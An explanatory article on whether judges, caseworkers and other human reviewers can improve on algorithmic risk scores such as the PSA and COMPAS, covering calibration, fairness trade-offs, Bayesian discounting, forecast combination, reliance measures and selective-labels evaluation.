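# Human review of algorithmic risk scores: whether individuals, panels and juries can correct them

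## What risk scores are and why people are asked to review them

A risk score is an algorithm's estimate, based on recorded facts about a person, of how likely that person is to have a particular outcome, such as a new arrest or a missed court date. Courts, child-protection agencies, hospitals and employers use such scores to help decide whom to detain, investigate, treat or hire. About two thirds of the American counties in one survey reported using a score for defendants awaiting trial (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021, *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments*). Usually a judge, caseworker, doctor or recruiter makes the final decision after seeing the score, and is free to depart from it.

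### From recorded facts to a decision

In 2013 the philanthropy Arnold Ventures created the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points system for defendants awaiting trial. It uses nine facts about a defendant's age, charges and record to estimate how likely the defendant is to miss a court hearing, to be arrested again, and to be arrested again for a violent offense. *How the PSA Works*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, explains the method, which is simple enough to follow through one defendant's case.

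Suppose police arrest a thirty-year-old man for shoplifting. He has another charge pending, an old misdemeanor conviction, and a hearing he missed last year. Each of these three facts adds points to his score for failure to appear, with more points for facts that were more strongly correlated with missed hearings in past cases. A table converts his total to a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6.

A score of 4 leads to a recommendation only after somebody chooses a cut-off. With the PSA, local officials do this in advance, in a table that matches scores to conditions of release. Suppose the table in this man's county matches a 4 to release under weekly supervision. That action is the recommendation. The judge is the reviewer. The man's lawyer tells her that he missed last year's hearing because he was in the hospital. This is private information, a fact that the algorithm doesn't have. She may follow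 the recommendation or override it, for instance by releasing him without supervision. Her discount is how far her own estimate of his risk moves from the score.

Two other instruments appear often in the research. One is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial product from Northpointe, now called equivant, that rates defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. The company's *Official Response to Science Advances* says the risk score uses six inputs, not the 137 that critics had counted, and describes most of the others as measures of a person's needs.

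Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016 to score reports of suspected child abuse or neglect. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) gave the scale as 1 to 20. The county's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) explains that the score helps staff decide whether to screen a report in (send it for investigation) or screen it out, and that the highest scores make screening in the default but not mandatory.

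The stated outcome is seldom exactly what people care about. New arrests are used as a proxy for new crimes, but many crimes never reach the police, and arrests depend partly on where officers spend their time. Allegheny County (2019) described its tool as predicting later placement in foster care, while the county's current page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, refers to the likelihood of harm within two years. Placement is a decision by officials that overlaps with harm but is not the same thing, so a reviewer who is thinking about harm may disagree with a score that predicts placement without either being wrong.

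*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviewed the research on risk scores in criminal courts and concluded that most instruments in use rest on classical statistical models. Attempts to reconstruct COMPAS suggest that it is close to a weighted sum. The PSA's weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, with the results rounded to whole numbers. The review found only one working example of more advanced machine learning, a system at Pennsylvania's parole board. More complex methods may add little because the inputs are mostly a short list of items such as age and prior offenses.

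### How good the scores are

Accuracy, the share of predictions that come true, is often a misleading measure of a risk score. If one arrestee in twenty reoffends, predicting that nobody will is right 95% of the time. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, an investigation by an American newsroom, followed 7,214 defendants scored by COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, for two years. If a medium or high score (5 and up) counts as a prediction of reoffending, COMPAS was correct for 65% of them, by ProPublica's figures. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been correct for 55%.

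The false positive rate is the share of people who do *not* reoffend whom the score flags as higher risk, which was 32% in Broward County. The false negative rate, the share of people who do reoffend whom the score rates low, was 37%. Lowering the cut-off reduces the false negative rate but raises the false positive rate. No statistic can determine where the cut-off belongs, because that depends on how much worse it is to release someone who reoffends than to detain someone who would not have. Estimates of that ratio range from 2.6 to more than 15, according to *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017).

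Researchers who compare tools therefore prefer a measure that does not depend on the cut-off, usually the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Desmarais and colleagues found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 in independent studies with more than 500 participants. Burghart (2025) summarizes a meta-analysis that found a pooled AUC of 0.67 for tools used by police officers, and studies led by a tool's own developers reported notably better results than independent ones.

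These ranges are close, yet the first team called its results "good to excellent" and the second called its own "poor to moderate", so the adjectives are not very informative. An AUC of 0.70 means that the score ranks the wrong person higher in roughly three out of ten pairs. A reviewer would therefore have a good deal of room to improve on the score if they had better information.

AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people, so a tool could report twice everyone's true risk and keep the same AUC. A reviewer deciding whether to believe a score of "30%" needs to know whether the tool is calibrated, meaning that about 30% of people given that score go on to have the outcome. Without that information, the reviewer has little basis for deciding how far to depart from the score. Fazel and colleagues found calibration figures in only two of 36 studies, both of Static-99, a tool for predicting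 sexual reoffending. The tool predicted 90% more reoffending than occurred in one study and 30% more in the other, though the margin of error in the second was wide enough to include no excess.

### The COMPAS dispute and the limits of fairness

In May 2016, ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County and argued that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

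Northpointe answered that a flag meant much the same thing for both groups, since 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended. A separate response, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, disputed ProPublica's statistics and its conclusion of racial bias.

Both sets of figures came from the same data, and both were roughly right. Chouldechova showed why they had to diverge. The base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome, was 51% for Black defendants in the data and 39% for white defendants. Write *p* for the base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Then

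FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The table shows this with an invented score. In each group, it flags 60% of reoffenders, and 60% of its flags are correct.

| Per 1,000 people | Base rate 51% | Base rate 39% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 510 | 390 |
| Reoffenders flagged (60%) | 306 | 234 |
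| Everyone flagged, if 60% of flags are right | 510 | 390 |
| People flagged who do not reoffend | 204 | 156 |
| All people who do not reoffend | 490 | 610 |
| **False positive rate** | **42%** | **26%** |

The higher-risk group has more flags, and so more wrong flags, but fewer non-reoffenders, so a larger share of its non-reoffenders are wrongly flagged. The bottom row can be made equal only if one of the two 60% figures differs between the groups. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) contains a related result, that calibration conflicts with giving the reoffenders in each group the same average score and doing likewise for the non-reoffenders. In the words of *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017), "you can't have it all" unless the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

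Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a processing error had inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate in ProPublica's data from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error changes the PPV but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates at the center of ProPublica's complaint.

The equation holds for any sorting of people into two categories, so it still applies when a person, such as a judge, makes the decision. Anyone asking whether human review makes outcomes less biased therefore has to specify the measure of bias, because a reviewer who narrows the gap on one measure may widen it on another.

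### What a person can add, and what a person can spoil

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi offer a framework for comparing a human reviewer with a risk score. The algorithm uses only recorded facts (X), such as age, charges and prior record. The judge has X too, but she also has facts about the case that bear on the outcome and are missing from the data (U). Their examples are expressions of remorse and a gang tattoo. She is also exposed to cues that bear on the outcome weakly or not at all (ε, for noise), including demeanor and her own fatigue. The machine's prediction is f(X) and the human's is g(X, U, ε). The functions f and g also matter, because two predictors can combine the same facts differently, and an algorithm combines them the same way every time.

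In the shoplifting case, the hospital stay belongs to U, and the defendant's surly manner in court probably belongs to ε. The two are harder to separate in a real courtroom than on paper. The framework gives remorse as an example of a useful fact and demeanor as an example of noise, but a judge infers remorse largely from demeanor. Whether a given cue helps has to be checked against outcomes, because the reviewer's confidence in it is poor evidence.

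Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also distinguish three questions that people often confuse: how well the score predicts, whether it predicts better than a person does, and whether a person who has the score decides better than one without it. Even if the answer to the first two is yes, the answer to the third may be no. A judge may ignore a good score, and she may properly consider things other than risk, such as retribution at sentencing.

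Psychologists have argued over whether experts or formulas predict better since 1954, when Paul Meehl reviewed the available studies comparing "clinical" prediction, in which an expert weighs the evidence in his head, with "statistical" prediction, in which a formula combines it. He concluded that the literature strongly favored the formula, as *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005) recounts. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, later counted 136 studies and found that the formula almost always matched or beat the expert. The margin was modest in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, which found formulas about 10% more accurate on average and clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

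In criminal justice, the older evidence was weaker than its reputation suggested. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues re-examined the systematic reviews and found that two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, 89% had serious methodological limitations, and many used court or administrative decisions as a proxy for people's actual judgments of risk. A newer meta-analysis, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, included only direct comparisons, covering 31 studies and 45,673 risk judgments, and the tools were still more accurate. I would consider the second question mostly answered, except that these studies usually compare tools and people each working alone.

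 A person who reviews a score is in a different position, with the formula's answer already in hand.

Meehl himself gave the standard example of when to depart from a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the movies tonight, and you learn that he has just broken his leg. You should drop the prediction, because the broken leg is too rare an event for the formula to have taken into account, is beyond dispute, and makes it very unlikely that he will go.

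Most facts that reviewers learn are weaker evidence than that. The shoplifter's hospital stay is a reason to remove some or all of the points for his missed hearing, but his pending charge and old conviction still count. A judge who treats every such fact as a broken leg will override the score far too often.

Supporters of human review, whether by a single official, a panel or something like a jury of peers, hope it will correct both errors and bias in the scores. Reviewers might correct errors by bringing in facts that the algorithm lacks, so that person and score together do better than either alone, which researchers call complementarity. They might correct bias by noticing where past policing or agency decisions have distorted the records. These goals can conflict, since an override that improves accuracy may still widen a racial gap. Success at either is also hard to check, because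 nobody observes what a detained defendant would have done if released, a problem known as selective labels. The same problem affects the building of scores. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, about half of the 1.5 million cases collected for the PSA were unusable because the defendant had been detained or the data were incomplete.

One fear about human review is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong, which would make review a formality. Another is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm, especially after seeing it err, even when it is more accurate than the alternative. In the courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little sign of over-reliance and a good deal of overriding. Wildeman's *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026) found that caseworkers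 seldom changed a decision to match the score, though they did not resist it on principle. In Allegheny County, staff followed the default for 61% of the highest-scoring reports between December 2016 and November 2018, but we cannot tell from that figure alone whether they were right about the other 39%.

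## Working out how far a score should be discounted

A discount is accurate if it adjusts the score to the probability supported by all the evidence, including evidence that only the reviewer has. Whether Allegheny County's caseworkers overrode the highest scores too often depends on what they knew about those families and how much that knowledge should have changed their estimates of the risk. Reviewers can calculate how much a fact should change an estimate, but only if somebody can supply the necessary numbers.

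### Updating the odds

Suppose a well-calibrated score gives a defendant a 40% chance of missing his next hearing. The odds are the chance that he misses it divided by the chance that he doesn't, or 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67. The judge then learns that he has a steady job, which the tool does not record.

The strength of a new fact is its likelihood ratio: how common the fact is among people who have the outcome, divided by how common it is among people who don't. Say that 30% of defendants who miss hearings have steady jobs, against 60% of those who attend (all the figures in this example are invented). The ratio is 0.5, and the rule for updating is a multiplication:

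new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = 0.67 × 0.5 = 0.33

Odds of 0.33 are a probability of 25%, so the judge would take 15 points off the score.

That discount is too large, because people with steady jobs tend to be older and have shorter records, and their scores are already lower for both reasons. To get the right ratio, the judge needs to compare defendants *with the same recorded facts*. If 42% of those who miss hearings and 56% of those who attend have steady jobs, the ratio is 0.75. The new odds are then 0.5, which is a probability of 33%, so the accurate discount is 7 points.

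A judge who uses 0.5 anyway gives the defendant credit for the same evidence twice, once through the score and again through her own adjustment. Double counting can also hurt the defendant. A fact that the score fully accounts for justifies no further adjustment, and the PSA already adds points for a pending charge. A judge who notices the charge in the file, decides that it doubles the odds, and raises the estimate from 40% to 57% has therefore counted it twice.

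Double counting can do the most damage when two sources agree. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A patient flagged by one of them has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both flag the patient on separate evidence, the chance rises to 83.1%. But if both read the same X-ray and make the same mistakes, it stays close to 6.5%. A caseworker who reads an alarming file and then sees a high score computed from that file can easily mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

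In Amin and colleagues' model, the benefit of showing someone an AI's output equals the value of its new information minus the harm from combining it badly with what the person already knew. This benefit can be negative, so even an informative score can make a decision worse. How likely this is depends on the overlap, which they define as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. When overlap is low, seeing the output helps even someone who double counts the shared evidence. When overlap is moderate, it helps if the system is strong but does harm if the system is weak. When overlap is high, it is always better to let either the person or the system decide alone.

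A PSA score can be useful even to a judge who has read the file and knows nearly everything that goes into it, because the score may weigh those facts better. I think the model is too pessimistic about the score's value in this case. It assumes that people extract as much from each fact as the algorithm does, but the long record of formulas beating experts suggests that they don't.

A few rules follow for a reviewer with a new fact in hand:

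- **Fix the input where possible.** The shoplifter's hospital stay explains his missed hearing, so the judge can score him again without those points. The difference between the two results is about the most that the hospital stay can justify.
- **Don't multiply overlapping facts.** A steady job and a stable address might each have a ratio of 0.75, but people with jobs usually have addresses, so the second fact is worth less once the first is known.
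- **Bracket the answer.** Few courts have the counts needed for an exact ratio. If a fact has a ratio of 0.5 on its own and the score probably contains some of it, the answer usually lies between 25% and 40%.
- **Save large moves for very strong facts.** Moving from 90% to 10% takes a likelihood ratio of 1/81. Meehl's broken leg might qualify, but a good impression in court will not.

### Combining the score with a reviewer's own estimate

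Often a reviewer has only an overall view that the risk is closer to 20% than to 40%, with no single new fact behind it. Bates and Granger's 1969 formula for combining two forecasts of the same thing gives the weight her estimate deserves. *Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) restates the formula.

Let *s* be the typical size (the standard deviation) of the score's errors, *h* that of the human's errors, and *r* the correlation between the two. If neither forecast is biased, the weight on the human that minimizes the average squared error is

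w = (s² − r·s·h) / (s² + h² − 2·r·s·h)

and the score gets the rest. Suppose the reviewer's errors are half as large again as the score's, so that s = 1 and h = 1.5. The table shows what happens as the correlation rises. The last two columns give the average squared error, with the score alone set at 1.

| Correlation of errors (r) | Best weight on the reviewer | Result if score is 40% and reviewer estimates 20% | Error with best weight | Error if they split the difference |
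|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 34% | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 37% | 0.96 | 1.19 |
| 0.67 | 0% | 40% | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| 0.8 | −24% | 45% | 0.95 | 1.41 |

With independent errors, even this weaker forecaster should get almost a third of the weight. At a correlation of 0.5 she should get 14%, and the gain over the score alone is tiny. With these figures, averaging the two forecasts equally is less accurate than using the score alone once the correlation passes 0.25. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) also identify the correlation of errors as a key factor, and show that a decision-maker can guarantee an improvement when the errors are negatively correlated.

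The reviewer's weight reaches zero when r = s/h, which here is two thirds. This correlation arises when a reviewer reads the same file as the algorithm, reaches the same estimate, and adds random error from mood or fatigue. As Radchenko and colleagues point out, a forecast that is just another forecast plus noise should be ignored. To earn weight, a reviewer must have private information or make better use of the shared facts.

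Beyond that point, the best weight for the reviewer's forecast is negative. Her forecast and the score tend to miss in the same direction, and hers tends to miss by more, so the best estimate lies on the opposite side of the score from hers. No court should act on this, because small errors in measuring *r*, *s* and *h* change the weight greatly in this region. Forecasters usually set negative weights to zero for the same reason.

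Estimating the weight is difficult even in the ordinary range. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that uncertainty about the weights adds error, so a supposedly optimal combination can do worse than a plain average or even one of the original forecasts. The problem is severe for risk scores because a yes-or-no outcome is a noisy measure of one person's risk. Suppose reviewers typically differ from the score by 15 percentage points and about 40% of people have the outcome. By a rough calculation, an agency could then estimate the weight only to within 64 percentage points either way from 100 cases, and to within 14 from 2,000. An agency with a few hundred cases is probably better off choosing a modest weight in advance.

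Using a single weight for every case is also a simplification. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) writes the final prediction as a weighted average too, but lets the weight vary by case. This fits review better, because reviewers should get nearly all the weight when they have learned a decisive fact that the score doesn't reflect, such as a broken leg, and little or none if they have learned nothing new.

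### When the score is biased against a group

The formula assumes that each forecast's errors average out to zero. According to *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), Bates and Granger's procedure therefore starts by checking each forecast for bias and correcting it. Many people want human reviewers to make this kind of correction because they believe a score overstates the risk of some group.

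A reviewer can know that a score is biased without knowing how large the bias is. Suppose a score puts the risk at 40% for members of a group whose true risk is 30%. A reviewer who subtracts 10 points corrects the error exactly. Subtracting 5 leaves half of it in place, and subtracting 25 gives an estimate further from the truth than the original score. A correction in the right direction helps only if it is less than twice the size of the bias.

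The best weight for the reviewer depends on the same missing number, the size of the score's bias. Radchenko and colleagues include each forecast's bias in a version of the formula. With s = 1, h = 1.5 and r = 0.5 again, an unbiased reviewer should get 14% of the weight if the score is also unbiased. She should get 25% if the score's bias is half its typical random error, and 74% if the bias is twice that error. Knowing only that the score is biased is therefore not enough to set her weight.

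A reviewer cannot use a gap in false positive rates to work out how far to discount a score. ProPublica reported that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white defendants, but flagged Black defendants went on to reoffend at least as often as flagged white defendants. The gap is therefore no reason to discount Black defendants' scores.

If someone measures a gap in calibration, it is best corrected in the model. An analyst with thousands of cases can see that only 30% of a group's members with a score of 40% have the outcome, and can adjust the score once for everyone, where the law allows this. Reviewers see one case at a time and cannot detect the gap from any single case. If each of them guesses at a correction, similar people will be treated differently. Once the analyst has fixed the model, reviewers need to be told, or they will keep discounting scores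 for a bias that is no longer there.

This leaves reviewers to correct errors in individual records. A judge may learn that an arrest on a defendant's record resulted from mistaken identity. That is private information about a person, and she can treat it like any other new fact.

#### If the recorded outcome is biased

This changes if the outcome is recorded unequally. Suppose a score predicts arrest and is perfectly calibrated, so that 24% of people with a certain score are arrested again in each of two groups. Police arrest 60% of the people who reoffend in the first group and 80% in the second, which they patrol more heavily. Leaving wrongful arrests aside, the share who actually reoffend is 0.24 / 0.60 = 40% in the first group and 0.24 / 0.80 = 30% in the second. The score therefore overstates the second group's risk relative to the first's, and checking its calibration against arrests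 would not reveal this.

The size of the correction depends on the two arrest rates, which arrest records do not contain. If the second were 70% instead of 80%, the share reoffending would be 34%. An analyst would need outside evidence, such as surveys of victims or offenders, to choose between 70% and 80%. Without it, the reviewer has no better information than the model uses, and her own sense of who is dangerous may come from seeing the same arrests.

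An experiment with electricity forecasts shows why adding such a reviewer would not help. European grid operators publish a provisional figure for electricity use and a settled one later. Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, combined several forecasts and judged the result against the settled figure. The combination improved on the operators' own forecasts in four of seven zones when the correcting models learned from provisional figures, and in all seven when they learned from settled ones. The models trained on provisional data shared a bias that no weighted average of them could remove. The analogy with arrests is loose, but courts are worse off in one respect, because they never receive a settled count of crimes.

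### Disagreeing about risk and disagreeing about what to do

A judge who releases a defendant against the recommendation discounts the score only if she thinks it is too high. She may instead accept the score and think the risk is worth taking.

Estimating a defendant's risk and weighing the two possible errors are easy to separate on paper. Let *k* be how many times worse it is to release someone who reoffends than to detain someone who would not have. If only these errors matter, detention is the better choice when the risk is above 1 / (1 + k). Chouldechova's range for *k* ran from 2.6 to more than 15, which puts the cut-off between about 6% and 28%. Two judges who agree that a defendant's risk is 20% can therefore make opposite decisions without either misjudging the risk.

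A decision alone does not show which kind of disagreement led to it. In an experiment on predicting rearrest, participants gave both a probability and a yes-or-no answer, and no fixed rule linked the two. An agency that wants to know whether its reviewers estimate risk well should therefore ask them for a probability as well as a decision.

Caution can be built into the estimate itself. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, notes that the best weights change when errors in one direction do more harm than errors in the other. I would avoid this for risk scores, because nobody could tell a pessimistic estimate from a cautious policy. It is cleaner to aim for an accurate probability and set the cut-off according to how harmful each kind of error is.

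### Measuring how much reviewers rely on a score

Psychologists measure how far people move toward advice with the *weight of advice*. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, give the standard formula:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

A reviewer who starts at 20%, sees a score of 40% and settles on 35% has moved 15 of the 20 points towards the score, so her weight of advice is 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the score, and 1 would mean she adopted it. Weight of advice can be compared directly with the score's weight in the combination formula because they are the same quantity. With s = 1, h = 1.5 and r = 0.5, the formula gives the score a weight of 0.86, so she has under-weighted it.

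Bailey and colleagues describe 0.5 as the rational value, but the formula gives 0.5 only when the two sources are equally accurate. Across 129 datasets, they found averages from 0.32 to 0.48, depending on how good the advice seemed. These would be too low for a score that is much better than its reviewer and could be too high for a poor score.

An average can also mislead. Love, Gronau and colleagues explain in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) that someone who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it completely the other 30% has an average weight of 0.3 but never compromises. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, so *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death* (2022), which tested clinicians with a prognostic algorithm, had to exclude those cases. The measure also requires reviewers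 to make an estimate before they see the score, which a court or agency has to arrange.

For yes-or-no decisions, researchers use different measures. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found little agreement on which to use. The simplest are the agreement fraction (how often the final decision matches the advice) and the switch fraction (how often people change their minds to match it). Neither accounts for whether the advice was right. Ten of the studies took what the review calls the traditional view, in which accepting wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

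Another ten used a pair of measures that take the person's first answer into account. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switched to the advice when they were wrong at first and the advice was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they kept their first answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. These measures are more informative because they leave out cases where the person and the machine agreed from the start.

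All measures that grade advice as right or wrong can count bad luck as error when the advice concerns risk. If a tool recommends release for people with a 20% risk of rearrest, one in five will be arrested again. The measures then count each of those recommendations as wrong and the judge who followed it as over-reliant, even if no available evidence pointed to that arrest.

### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

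*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a related contradiction. In many experiments, people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow it too little. Yet by the traditional measures, most of their losses come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they follow it too much. To resolve this, the paper compares real people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and always chooses whichever judgment, the person's or the AI's, is more likely to be right.

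The framework covers cases where the reviewer's own first view differs from the recommendation. The *reliance level* is the share of these cases in which she follows the recommendation. In an invented example with 100 such disagreements, 60 are routine cases in which the recommendation is right 80% of the time. In the other 40, the reviewer has useful private information and is right 70% of the time.

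| Who decides | Times the recommendation is followed | Correct decisions expected |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's first view, always | 0 | 40 |
| Recommendation, always | 100 | 60 |
| Anna, who cannot tell the cases apart | 60 | 52 |
| Ben, who can, but overrides too seldom | 80 | 68 |
| Ideal decision-maker | 60 | 76 |

Anna follows the recommendation as often as the ideal decision-maker does, but she chooses which cases to override at random, and she does worse than the recommendation alone. Ben overrides half as often as he should, but only where he has private information, and he comfortably beats the recommendation.

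Guo and colleagues split the shortfall from the ideal into two parts. *Reliance loss* is what a person would lose by following the advice at the wrong rate, even if they chose the best cases for it. *Discrimination loss* is the rest, which comes from failing to tell cases where the advice is better from cases where it is worse. Ben's 8 lost decisions are all reliance loss, and Anna's 24 are all discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues then divide each figure by the most that combining the two sources could have gained, here 76 − 60 = 16, which makes Ben's loss 0.5 and Anna's 1.5.

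The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Anna needs to know where the tool tends to fail and what it leaves out, because telling her to trust it more, or less, would not teach her which cases to override. Ben needs to hear that his overrides are good and that he should make more of them.

Guo and colleagues reanalyzed three experiments this way. In one, where people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from consulting them. In another, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI of similar ability. The original researchers suspected that explanations of the AI's answers had not helped because people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that participants did over-rely on it, but that this accounted for little of their loss. Most of the loss came from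 accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions. In the third, the rearrest experiment, people who made a prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss.

To apply the framework, a working court or agency needs the reviewer's initial judgment as well as the final decision. It also needs an estimate of how well an ideal decision-maker would do, which is hard to get when no two case files are alike. For this estimate, Guo and colleagues mainly used an upper bound that treats every observed outcome as foreseeable, though a more conservative method supported the same conclusions. The framework also covers only choices between two options, whereas a reviewer who gives a percentage can settle anywhere between her own estimate and the score. The nearest equivalent for her is to check whether her weight of advice is about right on average,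 and whether it is lower in cases where she has information that the algorithm lacks.

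## Checking whether overrides improve on the score

Most agencies do not record a reviewer's first estimate. They usually do record scores, final decisions and, for some people, later outcomes. An analyst can use these records to test whether overrides help, but must first decide what to compare.

### Three comparisons

A court can let judges decide alone, let them decide after seeing a score, or follow the score automatically. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for comparing all three.

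Suppose judges are wrong in 24% of cases when they decide alone and in 21% when they have the score, while following the score automatically would be wrong in 18%. The score has improved the judges' decisions, but their overrides have made the results worse than if they had always followed it. The comparison of 24% with 21% is relevant to a county deciding whether to give judges the score, and the comparison of 21% with 18% to deciding whether judges should be free to override it. Most research on experts and formulas compares experts alone with the formula alone, here 24% with 18%, which doesn't show how well experts decide when they have the formula's result.

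### One judge and 1,000 defendants

In a hypothetical example, a judge who sees the score decides 1,000 cases. She releases 800 defendants, and 144 of them (18%) commit a new offense or miss court. If the court had instead released the 800 defendants with the lowest scores, 740 of them would have been the same people.

| Judge's decision | Decision by score alone | Defendants | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
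| Release | Release | 740 | 110 |
| Release | Detain | 60 | 34 |
| Detain | Release | 60 | Unknown |
| Detain | Detain | 140 | Unknown |

The score's list includes 110 known failures and 60 people whose outcomes are unknown because the judge detained them. The score's failure rate is therefore between 13.8% (110 / 800), if none of the 60 would have failed, and 21.3% (170 / 800), if all of them would have. The judge's 18% falls within this range, so we cannot tell from the file alone whether her overrides helped.

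This is the selective labels problem, which Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues analyze in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017).

Among the 740 low-scoring people the judge released, 110 failed, a rate of 14.9%. That rate may be too low for the 60 she detained despite their low scores, because if she had good reasons, they were riskier than the people she released. Using 14.9% for the whole low-scoring group assumes that outcomes are "missing at random", so that released people can stand in for detained people with the same recorded facts. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a single estimate only under this assumption, and only if every recorded type of person has some chance of release. When the judge sees facts that are missing from the data, the paper gives a range. Such private information is the main reason for having a judge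 review the score, so an analyst who assumes outcomes are missing at random has largely assumed the answer to whether her overrides improve on it.

The comparison depends only on the two groups of 60. The judge released 60 high-scoring people, and 34 of them (57%) failed. Her overrides reduced failures only if more than 34 of the 60 low-scoring people she detained would have failed if released. The 140 people whom both she and the score would detain don't affect the result.

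She overrode the score in 120 of 1,000 cases (12%). At that rate, she could have lowered the failure rate by 3.3 percentage points or raised it by 4.3, so the override rate alone doesn't show whether she should override more or less. Override rates also depend on things other than skill. Even an excellent judge will override often if the county sets a bad cut-off.

A low override rate doesn't necessarily mean that judges agree with the score. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the drawbacks of certain decisions for the judge. One likely drawback is blame, since a judge who releases someone against a recommendation can't cite it in defence if that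 person reoffends.

### Why the release rates have to match

Suppose the county's actual cut-off would release 900 people, of whom 20% would fail. The judge's 18% now looks better, but she detains 100 more people, and a judge who detained everyone would have no failures. To separate skill from strictness, the analyst sets the score's cut-off to release as many people as the judge does.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compare bail judges with an algorithm set to release the same share of defendants as each judge does. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does will match its results even if she prefers to release fewer people, so any difference comes from ranking defendants differently. Matching the rates also makes the result easier to interpret, because each failure avoided means one fewer person detained who would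 have stayed out of trouble. The comparison cannot show whether a given release rate, such as 80%, is the right one.

### What narrows the range

Analysts have several ways to recover some of the missing outcomes, or at least to limit what they could be.

#### Randomizing who sees the score

In the trial design that Ben-Michael and colleagues analyze, chance determines in each case whether the judge sees the score. Suppose each arm of a trial has 1,000 cases (the numbers are again invented):

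| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 800 | 820 |
| Released and failed | 144 | 140 |
| Released and did not fail | 656 | 680 |

Nobody knows how many detained people would have stayed out of trouble, so the total number of mistakes in each arm is unknown. But the trial can still measure the difference between the arms, because randomization gives both about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. Per 1,000 cases, judges with the score released 24 more of these people, so they must have wrongly detained 24 fewer. They also had 4 fewer failures, which makes 28 fewer mistakes if both kinds count equally.

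The same trial can give only a range for how well the score would perform alone, because it has no arm in which decisions follow the score alone. The range is narrower when judges and the score agree more often. In the release example, the range is 7.5 points wide because 60 outcomes are missing. With 20 missing, it would be 2.5 points wide.

The design requires that showing the score affect outcomes only through the judge's decision. This condition fails if the judge tells a defendant that he is "high risk" and he behaves differently as a result. The design also requires that a score shown in one case have no effect on later cases. A judge who sees scores in half her cases may learn what tends to produce a high one and use that knowledge in the other half, which would hide part of the score's effect.

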